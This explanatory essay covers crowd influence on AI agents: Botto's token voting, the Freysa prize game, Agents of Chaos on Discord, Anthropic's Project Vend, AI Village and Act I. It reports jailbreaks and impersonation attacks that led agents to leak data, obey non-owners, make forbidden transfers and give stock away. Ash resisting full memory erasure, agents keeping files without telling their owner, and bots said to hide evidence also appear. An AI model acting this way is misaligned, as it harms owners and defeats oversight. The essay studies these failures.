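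Botto openly pays its voters to come back each week. The payments also give them a reason to choose a picture they don't like if they think it will sell for more. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that voters may be torn between their own taste and what will sell. Botto's training doesn't use sale prices, but buyers' tastes can still affect it through voters who try to predict them.

By Botto's own count, 1,719 people voted in 2024, and 48 auctions brought in 278.7 ether. Chung and Holland report more than 28,000 members, about 5,000 of them active, and over $6 million in sales since 2021. Botto's review of 2025 lists 52 new works and revenue of 644.7 ether ($1.84 million), including 138.3 ether that went to voters. The totals for the two years aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figure includes revenue from a separate project and 100 ether from the sale of one picture from Botto's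 first year.

A picture that wins the vote is no longer guaranteed to sell. In March 2026, holders approved a minimum price of 1 ether by 51.2% to 48.8%. MannyBotto had proposed the minimum in *BIP-93*, citing a slow market. Pictures that don't reach it stay in the treasury.

### What a large holder can do

Anyone who logs in gets 100 voting points a week, and every staked token adds one more. Somebody with 100,000 staked tokens has about as many points as 1,000 people with none. Those tokens cost less than $6,000 at the March 2026 price Chung and Holland give, and they add the same number of points every week.

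Large holders apparently used this power. In May 2026, *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed that no wallet should be able to put more than 100,000 points on one picture, partly to reduce "last-minute single-voter dominance of mint outcomes". (Minting means recording the winning picture on the blockchain.) Holders rejected the cap by 2.12 million tokens to 1.29 million. Votes on proposals also count by stake, so the people the cap would have restricted had the most say in whether to adopt it. These votes are public, so anyone can check whether those people defeated it.

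According to Yu and Wohl (2026), in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*, the weekly votes on pictures take place inside Botto's app, where outsiders can't inspect them. If the project released the votes, an investigator could recount each round without a particular voter. Suppose one picture wins by 400,000 points to 350,000, and a single wallet gave it 100,000 of those points. Without that wallet it would have had 300,000 and lost, so the wallet decided the result. The recount assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way, which is safe if the wallet voted in the final minute, but less so if it voted early and others gave up on their favourites. The recount also can't measure the effect of lobbying. Klingemann and colleagues write that holders campaign for pictures on Discord and Twitter, especially in the last 24 hours of a round.

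A large holder has much less influence on what Botto learns than on which picture it auctions. In training, 500 votes from separate people count for more than 2,000 from one person. One rich voter may therefore choose the picture auctioned this week, while next week's pictures reflect what most people liked. *BIP-100* (MannyBotto, 2026), a later change that holders approved in June, lets a large holder put points into a pool and invite other wallets to vote with those points. Unless the training accounts for this, one person's points could look like the opinions of many separate voters.

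### A filter trained on votes

Botto's guide to how it makes art gives the example of a popular picture with flowers in it. In response to the votes, the program puts more floral words in its prompts, and the taste model lets more floral pictures through. The taste model therefore also limits which pictures people can vote for next.

Suppose Marrow starts making pictures, half of turnips and half of bowls of soup. Each week a filter selects 100 to show its followers. The followers' taste never changes. Given one picture of each, they pick the turnip 60% of the time. The filter sets the turnips' share of next week's 100 pictures equal to their share of this week's votes.

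In the first week there are 50 turnips and 50 soups, and turnips get 60% of the votes. In the second week there are 60 turnips, each still one and a half times as popular as a soup, so turnips' share of the votes is

(60 × 1.5) ÷ (60 × 1.5 + 40) = 69%

| Week | Turnips among the 100 pictures | Turnips' share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 69% |
| 3 | 69 | 77% |
| 4 | 77 | 84% |
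| 5 | 84 | 88% |
| 6 | 88 | 92% |

The numbers for each week's pictures exactly match the previous week's votes, which suggests that followers decide what Marrow shows. But votes also tend to follow the pictures shown in the same week, as if followers come to like whatever Marrow shows them. In six weeks, a mild preference has become nearly unanimous, although nobody's taste has changed.

Now suppose that in week 7 the followers get tired of turnips, and from then on they pick the soup 60 times in 100. They have 92 turnips and only eight soups to choose from, so turnips still get 88% of the votes. Soup won't win a majority until week 13, even though the followers have preferred it since week 7.

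Because Botto shows pictures in pairs, an investigator can tell these explanations apart by looking only at pairs of one turnip and one soup. If turnips win 60% of these pairs every week, the filter has changed the vote totals but not the voters' preferences. If they win 60% at first and 75% a few months later, the followers may have learned to like what they kept seeing.

A filter can also leave room for surprises. If Marrow's filter chose 20 of the 100 pictures at random, the number of turnips would level off at about 76 instead of approaching 100. Klingemann, quoted in *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event* (2022), said Botto similarly mixes likely favourites with pictures unlike those its audience has seen, so that it won't fall too quickly into repetition or "just trying to please". The effect depends on the number of such pictures, which the documentation doesn't give.

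Botto's voting page acts as a second filter. It scores each picture by how often people choose it, and 80% of the time it shows one with a top score. New pictures keep a perfect score until they have been viewed ten times. If all 350 new pictures were equally good, about 19 would still, by chance, win no more than two of their first ten comparisons, and voters would then see them much less often. Most voters don't see many of the pictures anyway, according to Botto's *BIP-98*, which proposed cutting the pool to 512.

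### Did voters shape Botto's style?

No study has separated the voters' effect on Botto from the taste model's effect on the voters. Yu and Wohl describe control over Botto as "distributed but asymmetrical" because the community chooses only among pictures that the taste model has selected. They base this on the project's own documents and leave the analysis of voting patterns to future work.

The closest thing to evidence is an essay by Estorick (2026), in a book that BottoDAO published, on the first 52 works the project sold. Over that year, the range of colours narrowed, and human figures became less common while animals and other nonhuman forms became more common. Estorick attributes the works' look to both the crowd's preferences and the limits of the image models, but the sold works alone can't show how much each contributed. They are also a poor record of what most voters liked, because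 a few large holders may have chosen some of them.

The rejected pictures would help explain why so few winners include people. If people appear in 30% of everything the program makes and 30% of the 350 pictures in the weekly selection, but only 10% of the winners, the voters are avoiding them. If people appear in 30% of all the pictures, 12% of the selection and 10% of the winners, the filter accounts for most of the drop, though it may have learned from earlier votes to avoid them. If people are already rare among the unfiltered pictures, the cause is in the prompts or the image models. The first few weeks would be the most informative, since the filter had hardly any votes to learn from then.

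In May 2026, holders approved a trial that could also help. *BIP-96* (MannyBotto, 2026) proposed that for one period the program should publish its own choice from the 20 leading pictures each week, next to the voters' winner. If it chose at random, it would match the voters in at most about one of 12 weeks, and the probability of four or more matches would be only 0.2%. Frequent matches would show that the model can predict the voters' choices or that it gives weight to the leaderboard. It would be more interesting if the choices often differed, because that would mean voters do more than approve whatever the filter ranks highest.

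The program already chooses without a vote in the thirteenth week, but voters still have some influence because it picks the old picture of its own that is most closely related to the period's previous 12 works, all chosen by vote. It has more freedom over themes. Voters used to choose from a list the program proposed, but Chung and Holland report that in early 2026 it picked a theme itself for the first time, "Collapse Aesthetics".

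### Whether people follow the rules

Botto's rules allow people to guide the pictures only by voting. Klingemann enforces this rule and is the only person who works on the AI part of the code. If he adjusted the taste model to his own preferences, voters would see a slightly different set of 350 pictures and have no way to tell. There is no sign that he has done so. Since July 2024 he has been allowed to add image models and prompting techniques without a separate vote, provided he stays within limits and documents them. The project has discussed using cryptographic proofs so that people wouldn't have to trust him.

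The rules for votes have not always held either. In *BIP-103*, MannyBotto (2026) asked BOTTO holders in June to retroactively approve some passes that gave their owners voting points and had been introduced without the DAO's approval. The admission is awkward because extra points dilute everyone else's. Still, holders could check the passes against a rule, whereas there was no published rule for how Ayrey chose which branches of Truth Terminal's output to publish.

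### Paying to argue with Freysa

Freysa's developers gave it one main instruction, never to release the money in its prize fund. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to get it to do so. According to Bitcoinist, the game opened on 22 November 2024, and messages initially cost about $10. The price rose exponentially, with a limit of $4,500. The fund received 70% of each fee and the developers received 30%.

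Within a week somebody won. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* counts 482 attempts by 195 players, a last message priced at $449.22, and a prize of $47,316.05. The winner misled the model about the purpose of the function that released the money, so it made the transfer apparently without realising that it was breaking its instruction. (The Decoder writes that fees reached $4,500, but that was the limit.)

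The price of a message rose from $10 to $449.22 in 481 steps, or about 0.8% per message. Fees rising at that rate would total about $56,000, with nearly $17,000 going to the developers and the other 70%, about $39,000, going to the prize fund. That is less than the prize, so the developers may have put some money in at the start, or the ether in the fund may have risen in value. If the whole prize came from fees, players paid about $67,600 and the developers kept about $20,000.

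### What kept people paying?

The developers' rules gave people a financial reason to play. At the end, a message cost $449 and the prize was $47,316, so a message was worth sending for anyone who thought it had at least a 0.95% chance of winning. If it failed, $314 of the fee went into the prize fund, which made the game more attractive to the next player. Because the prize rose with the price, a message could still look worth sending when it cost 45 times as much as at the start.

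Only one message in 482 succeeded. A player who expected average odds would have valued the last message at about $98. Those who paid $449 must have thought they were cleverer than the others, enjoyed playing, or both. Price also affected what people wrote. According to *Tricking an AI Out of $50,000*, some early players sent only "hi", while later ones invented security warnings and elaborate arguments.

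The effect of Freysa's replies is much less clear. The post that news sites quoted most, in which Freysa announced that "Humanity has prevailed" and praised the 195 "brave humans", appeared after the game ended. It can't have kept anyone paying in that game, though it may have attracted people to later ones. The developers also promoted Freysa themselves, claiming, according to ChainCatcher, that it was a pivotal moment in the history of AI whether or not anyone won.

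Freysa's replies during the game could have encouraged people more subtly. If Freysa told a player that their argument had nearly worked, the player might pay to try again. Researchers could use the logs to check whether players who got warm refusals came back more often than those who got curt ones. Neighbouring messages cost almost the same, so price would hardly affect the comparison. However, players who write better messages may get warmer replies and may also be more determined anyway. To separate the effect of tone from that of determination, the developers could have randomly switched Freysa between a friendly and a blunt style. Without such a test, the rules are enough to explain the payments, and there is no good evidence that Freysa steered anyone into paying.

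The developers earned more the longer the game lasted, about $135 per message by the end, so they had a reason to want the agent to hold out. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, the standing instruction was public, and players could read the developers' code. Publishing the code doesn't prove that the same program answered the players, though an attestation could have proved it. But anyone with the same model could send it the losing messages again. If it gave in to 50 of them under the published instruction, that would be a reason to question why it gave in to none of them during the game.

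### The messages that failed

Freysa's record includes the 481 messages that failed as well as the one that worked, which is an advantage over almost everything known about Truth Terminal and AIXBT. On X, an investigator can see the coin that Truth Terminal endorsed, but not every pitch that it or Ayrey ignored. An attacker used messages to get AIXBT to send away its ether, but we don't know how many people had tried before.

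The winning message very likely caused the transfer, because the model had refused every time before and then released the money in response to a message designed to make it do so. Social feeds seldom provide evidence this direct, since many people talk to the agent at once and a human may decide what it publishes.

A single success doesn't show how reliable the trick was, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the developers reran the final conversation 100 times and the model paid out in 95, the winner had found a dependable weakness. If it paid out in only three, the winner was also lucky, and some of the 481 losing messages may have been just as good.

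## Bots shared by many people in one chat

A bot in a group chat has a harder job than Freysa, which could treat all 195 of its players alike because it was supposed to refuse them. The group bot is supposed to help every member, and the members want different things. They also see each other's requests and the bot's answers, so one member can influence the others through the bot.

Many of these bots run on Discord, a chat service made up of separate communities called "servers". Each server has channels for different conversations.

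### Whose words count?

In a group chat, a model reads its operator's instructions and a transcript in which dozens of people may be speaking, rather than one person's messages as in a private chat. Each message has a name on it. The instructions may say that one person is in charge, but the model can apply that rule only by reading the names and judging what people say about themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment with agents on Discord, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom they might affect and what they owe to each. The agents in the experiment tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, spoke most recently or applied the most pressure.

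Ordinary software can enforce some ranks among chat members. Before it makes a payment or deletes a file, the program can check the sender's permanent account number and refuse everybody except the operator. It can't do the same for the bot's opinions, jokes or choice of subject. Those depend on what everyone in the chat has written, so a member with no special permissions can still change what the bot tells the others.

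How much someone writes matters too. If the program shows the model the last 30 messages and one member wrote 18 of them, that member wrote 60% of the messages the model reads.

### Two members with opposite requests

Suppose Marrow's operator adds it to the Discord server of a gardening club, whose 40 members are about to vote on what to plant in an empty bed. Each time the program runs, the model receives its instructions ("help the club and be friendly"), its saved notes and the last 30 messages.

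At 7:00 on Monday evening, Dana asks Marrow to remind everyone each evening to vote for turnips. Marrow agrees and saves a note: "Every evening, remind the club to vote for turnips." At 7:04 Joel asks it to stop, because he wants beans and thinks a bot shouldn't take sides. Marrow apologises and promises to stay neutral, but doesn't change the note. The members then exchange 50 messages about slugs.

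At 7:00 on Tuesday, a timer starts the program. The model receives the note and the last 30 messages, which are all about slugs and don't include Dana's request or Joel's objection. It posts a cheerful reminder to vote for turnips, and Ruth, who joined the club that morning, votes for them.

Joel spoke last in the conversation, but only Dana's request was in the notes. If Ruth would otherwise have voted for beans, Dana has steered her without Ruth knowing that Dana was involved. That is covert steering by the definition used here, even though Dana made her request in front of the whole club. An investigator who read only Tuesday's messages would conclude that Marrow had its own reasons for promoting turnips. With a log of who prompted each note and when, the investigator could trace the promotion to Dana.

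The operator could also replay Monday's conversation 100 times as it happened and 100 times with the two requests swapped. If Marrow sides with the second speaker about 85 times in each set, it follows whoever spoke last. If it sides with Dana 85 times in both, the cause is something other than speaking order, perhaps the jokes about turnips in its character file.

### How a request outlives the conversation

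AI Village, a public project in which AI agents work together in a group chat, shows how a memory like Marrow's can develop over months. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that after every 40 actions, the program encourages each agent to note whatever it wants to remember. The agent then starts a new session with only those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent shortens them. They carry over even when the organisers give the agents a new goal.

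Some messages survive rewriting better than others. Suppose each rewrite keeps 90% of ordinary remarks, such as "I'd prefer beans", but 98% of those phrased as standing rules, such as "always remind us". After ten rewrites, about 35% of the remarks (0.9¹⁰) and 82% of the rules (0.98¹⁰) are left. Members who phrase their requests as rules would then influence the bot for much longer.

Notes can also change meaning. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the Village's agents, listed some threads to avoid because agents there were only talking to themselves. After it condensed its memory, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Anyone who saw only the later note might have looked for a person who had given the agent that idea, but nobody had. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of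 Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, describing the difficulty: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her. She did not own the agents and had no authority over them, but each opened a permanent file on her that grew with every exchange. The files used their owner's storage, and neither agent told him.

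### When the bot speaks

The simplest rule is that a bot answers when someone calls it. Discord once added an AI bot called Clyde, which joined a conversation when a member typed "@Clyde". Other bots run on a timer. Shapira and colleagues' agents used OpenClaw, which wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. The AI Village agents act continuously for as long as the organisers run them.

A bot that answers only when called gives the most answers to the people who call it most often. If the gardening club calls Marrow 20 times a day and 12 of those calls are Dana's, 60% of its answers will be about whatever interests her. The other members read those answers too, so Marrow may seem to have adopted her interests. Limiting each person to one answer an hour would reduce this, though Dana could still ask a friend to call Marrow for her.

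Bots that answer each other can keep a conversation going without people. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. They got the idea from an earlier incident in which two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation and their panicked owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the two agents every few messages.

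### The first famous failure

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, people had got it to post racist and sexist remarks, in some cases by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft took it offline less than a day after its release.

The internet partly corrupted Tay, as is often said, but the posts in which Tay repeated a user's words are not evidence of what it had learned. A small group of users steered the bot, and nobody seems to have measured whether it had a lasting effect on the people who read its posts.

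### How agents treated people who did not own them

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were far more capable than Tay. Shapira and colleagues put six agents on two Discord servers. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each had an owner, an email account and files that served as its memory, and could rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

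The agents carried out most requests from strangers unless they looked plainly harmful, even when the requests didn't benefit the owner. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it when he asked for the emails that contained it. The agents seem to have judged requests mainly by how they sounded, and much less by who made them.

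People could also get their way by pressuring an agent. An agent called Ash published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered, and Ash kept making larger concessions. It deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the server, though it refused to erase its memory entirely. The owner's word counted for more with Ash, but only once he stepped in. He told Ash that the server was its own and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash, which had been promising to leave for more than an hour, immediately agreed to stay.

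The information an agent had about someone also depended on the channel. Ash recognised a researcher posing as its owner in a channel where the two had already talked. When the researcher opened a new private chat, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the false identity.

One person could influence everybody else through an agent. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written set of rules for the server, which he could still edit. He later changed the rules and asked Ash to enforce them, and Ash removed several people from the server, including other researchers. To the people removed, the decision would have appeared to come from Ash. Ash also shared the document with other agents without being asked. In another test, a researcher posing as the owner got Ash to email its contacts an alarming accusation that she had made up. Several people wrote to her about it within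 minutes.

The agents resisted many other attempts. When a researcher made the same request of two agents, one refused and the other complied. The first then warned the second that the request looked like manipulation, and the second said it would stop complying with such requests from her. Both agents also rejected a claim that someone had stolen their owner's account, but they checked by asking that same account, so their agreement was weak evidence that the claim was false.

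The company that supplies the model can also affect a group chat. One of the Kimi agents repeatedly stopped with an error while answering questions about politically sensitive subjects, including the imprisonment of a Hong Kong publisher. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Moonshot AI's service. If they are right, a company outside the chat was deciding which answers the members could read.

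The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often they do, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

Most of the influence ran from people to agents. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when they were free to act alone. When an agent did affect other people, as with the removals and the false accusation, a researcher had led it to do so. The study recorded some lasting changes to the agents' files but did not measure any lasting effect on the researchers, who were there to test the agents.

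### A shopkeeper that could be talked into anything

People in a workplace can have a simpler reason to influence a shared bot, such as getting a free snack. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. Claudius talked to its customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

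According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, staff persuaded Claudius in Slack messages to provide numerous discount codes. Many other customers then used those discounts to get their own quoted prices reduced. If Claudius had served each customer separately, each one would have had to persuade it again. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although an employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. If the shop bought a drink for $2.40 and sold it for $3.00, a hundred sales at full price would make a profit of $60. If 99 of the buyers paid the discounted price of $2.25, the shop would instead lose $14.25. Claudius told the employee that this was "an excellent point", but Anthropic reports that it did not reliably learn from such mistakes.

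The same willingness to please was sometimes useful, as when an employee asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk and Claudius quickly found two suppliers. Still, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes the second phase, acknowledges that "mischievous" employees had goaded the shopkeeper, Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic then gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which calls the results mixed. Anthropic had also moved the shop to newer models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the manager. To find out, Anthropic could have had Seymour Cash review only a random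 half of the discount requests.

The Wall Street Journal tried the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, with even worse results. Its journalists persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that they had talked it into buying. Seymour Cash then took over as manager, but it read the same kind of messages as Claudius and could be tricked in the same way. A journalist used forged company documents to undermine its authority, and everything became free again.

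In both places, the customers clearly influenced the agent. Claudius cultivated them in the sense that free goods bring people back, but this doesn't look like a plan, since it had been told to make money and was losing it. Neither trial appears to have measured whether the shop changed its customers' habits. A simple check would be whether staff who had once received a discount asked for more discounts than equally frequent customers who had paid full price, though the first group may just like haggling.

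### The viewers in the AI Village

Project Vend's customers mostly wanted things for themselves. When AI Village opened in April 2025, its agents were raising money for charity, and anyone watching could write to them. In *Introducing the AI Village*, Binksmith asked whether viewers would help or hinder the agents, and viewers did both.

The project began with four agents, each with its own computer. *Season 1 Recap*, by Tekofsky, reports that they ran for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. A summary from AI Digest, the project's publisher, says 38 days, but a language model wrote it and it carries a warning about inaccuracies. A critical post, *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, puts the result at $8.27 an hour per agent, which is the $1,984 total divided by 60 hours and four agents.

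Viewers made many unrelated requests. On the first day, one got an agent to play the word game Wordle. Others got agents to watch cat videos, build an arcade game, plan a trip to Warsaw and write maths exercises in Spanish. One agent tried to start a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. Tekofsky writes that the organisers had to moderate the chat sooner than they had planned.

But people also helped the agents fix problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful of them, drafted an email thanking donors to encourage them to give again. It made up an address for the email and did not work out why it could not be delivered until a human explained. The agent apparently chose this form of cultivating as a way to reach the organisers' goal.

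The organisers closed the chat to viewers after August 2025. Binksmith explains that the early agents needed help because they were so bad at using computers, but later ones could manage without it. Closing the chat also made it easier to tell which strategies were the agents' own. The agents still read the web and sometimes received suggestions by email, so Binksmith says only that they "probably" invented their strategies themselves.

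In April 2026 the organisers repeated the fundraiser with newer models and no viewers in the chat. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that the agents raised $510 from 17 donors. That is 74% less than in 2025, although Tekofsky considers the newer agents far more capable. The agents made several websites and a promotional video but aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents.

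Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to a lack of interest from viewers, who had been the main donors in 2025. Closing the chat may have contributed by making the project less fun to follow. But an AI fundraiser was also no longer a novelty, and the models and their methods had changed. The two fundraisers differ in too many ways to show how much the open chat helped. The organisers could learn more by opening the chat on randomly chosen days, or just by counting how many of the 2025 donors had written in it.

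It is also unclear how much of the money was given because of the agents. Some viewers may have already been giving to similar charities and only redirected their donations.

The agents usually asked for money openly. In a 2026 post, *We hit $205 raised*, an agent asked readers to become "Donor #6" and pointed out that the money went directly to the charity, Médecins Sans Frontières. The post was steering if it brought in a new donation, but it was not covert.

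Even with the public out of the chat, the organisers still limit what the agents do. They give the agents a goal, usually every week, and send a few more messages if necessary. An agent also needs their permission before it contacts someone who hasn't written to it first. The organisers approve a message only if they think it will substantially benefit the recipient, a rule they introduced because agents often overestimated the benefit or ignored it. Because the organisers select which messages are sent, we can't judge how considerate the agents are from the ones strangers receive.

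AI Village has unusually good records. The organisers have released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and viewers can see when humans intervene. Researchers could use the transcripts from the months when the chat was open to replay a session without the viewer's message and see whether the agent still abandons the fundraiser to play Wordle.

The viewers clearly influenced the agents, and the agents probably influenced some donors. Nobody seems to have measured whether those donors later gave more to charity than they otherwise would have. The persuasion experiment with real donations tested for a lasting effect and did not detect one.

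### Act I: the logs and the legends

Act I deliberately put people and agents together, whereas AI Village's organisers eventually separated them. A developer known as ampdot and a writer known as janus built Act I in 2024 on a Discord server where people and many different models talked as equals. Ampdot's fundraising page on Manifund, *Act I*, lists models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with bots that played fictional and historical characters.

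According to Solana Compass' *Act I*, users called a bot by naming it or replying to it. They could hide a message from the bots by starting it with a full stop. Each bot could see only a limited number of past messages, and ampdot wrote that history didn't carry over from one channel to another.

The project became known through screenshots. One post, with 240,000 views, announced that AIs were evolving their own culture. Another, with 120,000, announced that AIs had plotted a revolution, changed their minds and tried to hide the evidence. In both cases, ampdot presented the post as an example of educating the public.

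The setting was more controlled than these posts suggest. About 20 to 30 people took part, all by invitation, and three or four were typically active on a given day. Ampdot said that the AIs had no unattended conversations, so people were present when the bots "plotted". They had also deliberately set up some of the bots without the usual assistant instructions to see how they would behave. In such a setting, one would expect a group of models to improvise a story about a revolution occasionally.

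The posts were also a few striking moments that people had chosen from a very large record. Ampdot expected Act I to produce at least 15 gigabytes of logs a day, and a dramatic conversation of 10 kilobytes would be one part in 1.5 million of that. Its share of the actual conversation would be larger, though still small, because logs of this kind store the same text again every time a bot reads it.

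According to ampdot, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused a request, other bots started refusing things as well. Bots also reportedly picked up each other's personalities, and several that ran on Claude Opus under different names came to describe themselves as one mind.

The logs could test the first claim, that Sonnet's refusals led other bots to refuse. Suppose the other bots refuse 30% of requests soon after Sonnet has refused one, and 8% at other times. They may be imitating Sonnet, or people may have been asking for worse things at those times. Replaying the same requests without Sonnet's messages would distinguish the two. If the other bots still refuse 28% of the requests that came soon after a Sonnet refusal, Sonnet had almost no effect. The shared identity among the Opus bots is easier to explain, since they were the same model and wrote alike.

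Ampdot said the main risk of failure was that the findings might never reach other researchers. One supporter complained that it was hard to follow what the research had found. Most of the evidence available to outsiders therefore consists of examples that enthusiasts chose.

For several weeks, Act I was janus's main way of using language models, and members wrote that they had learned a great deal. These comments appeared on a fundraising page and came mostly from donors, so they are a poor guide to what a typical member thought. No one appears to have tracked whether the bots had a lasting effect on members.

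The project also gained a following beyond its members when somebody launched a memecoin named after it, ACT, in October 2024. The coin's fans called ampdot a co-founder who held 6% of the supply. Ampdot wrote that they had never been comfortable with the coin and that it used their branding without permission. They later sold all their tokens. A commenter on Manifund made the unproven accusation that ampdot had manipulated the market by selling over $1 million worth of donated tokens after promising to stop. Manifund's Austin Chen replied that, from a cursory look, he saw nothing unusual for the crypto world and no reason to act.

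None of this shows that Act I's bots moved ACT's price. The price jumped most when the crypto exchange Binance listed the token in November 2024, and ACT's total value rose about twentyfold in ten hours to around $460 million. A bot on an invitation-only server could hardly have caused that rise. The Act I community warns visitors on its own wiki that if a crypto website sent them there, "they're scamming you".

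### Neuro-sama and its paying audience

Neuro-sama performs for a far larger audience than the few dozen people who took part in Act I. It is an AI VTuber run by a programmer known as Vedal. A VTuber is a streamer, normally a human, who appears as an animated character. Viewers write to Neuro-sama in a public chat during its broadcasts, and some pay to support the stream.

As with Marrow's feed on X, the program can't answer everyone, so its rules determine which messages get answers. In an invented example, 3,000 messages arrive in an hour and Neuro-sama answers 150 of them, giving the average message a 5% chance. If the rules guaranteed answers to 50 paid messages, the other 2,950 would compete for 100 answers and their chance would drop to 3.4%. People can therefore pay for influence over a performance even when nobody can buy control of the bot.

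The best-known study of Neuro-sama's fans, *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), looks at how people discover Neuro-sama, bond with it and help create the show. Survey respondents answered questions about how often they watched, what first attracted them, and whether they thought Neuro-sama had "a coherent and unique" personality. They also answered whether they could sometimes predict its reactions and whether they often thought about why it said certain things.

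Questions like these can show how attached fans are, and strong attachment would be good evidence that the stream had cultivated an audience, but not of who was responsible. A fan may be attached to the model's jokes, to Vedal, or to the other people in the chat. One possible attraction listed in the survey was the interesting way the community interacts with the AI, which is at least partly the community's own work.

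The answers also describe fans only at the time of the survey, so they can't show that Neuro-sama changed anyone. The survey included a useful question about whether people had already watched human VTubers regularly. Switching from a human streamer to Neuro-sama is a much smaller change than taking up a new habit.

Measuring a lasting effect would require following people from the time they start watching. Suppose researchers recruit 300 newcomers to Neuro-sama and 300 newcomers to a human VTuber, all of whom watch about five hours of streams a week. Six months later, the first group watches nine hours a week and the second watches six. The extra three hours might be due to the AI, but people who choose an AI streamer may already differ from the others. If both groups watch nine hours, the study shows no sign that the AI made a difference, and streaming itself may keep them watching.
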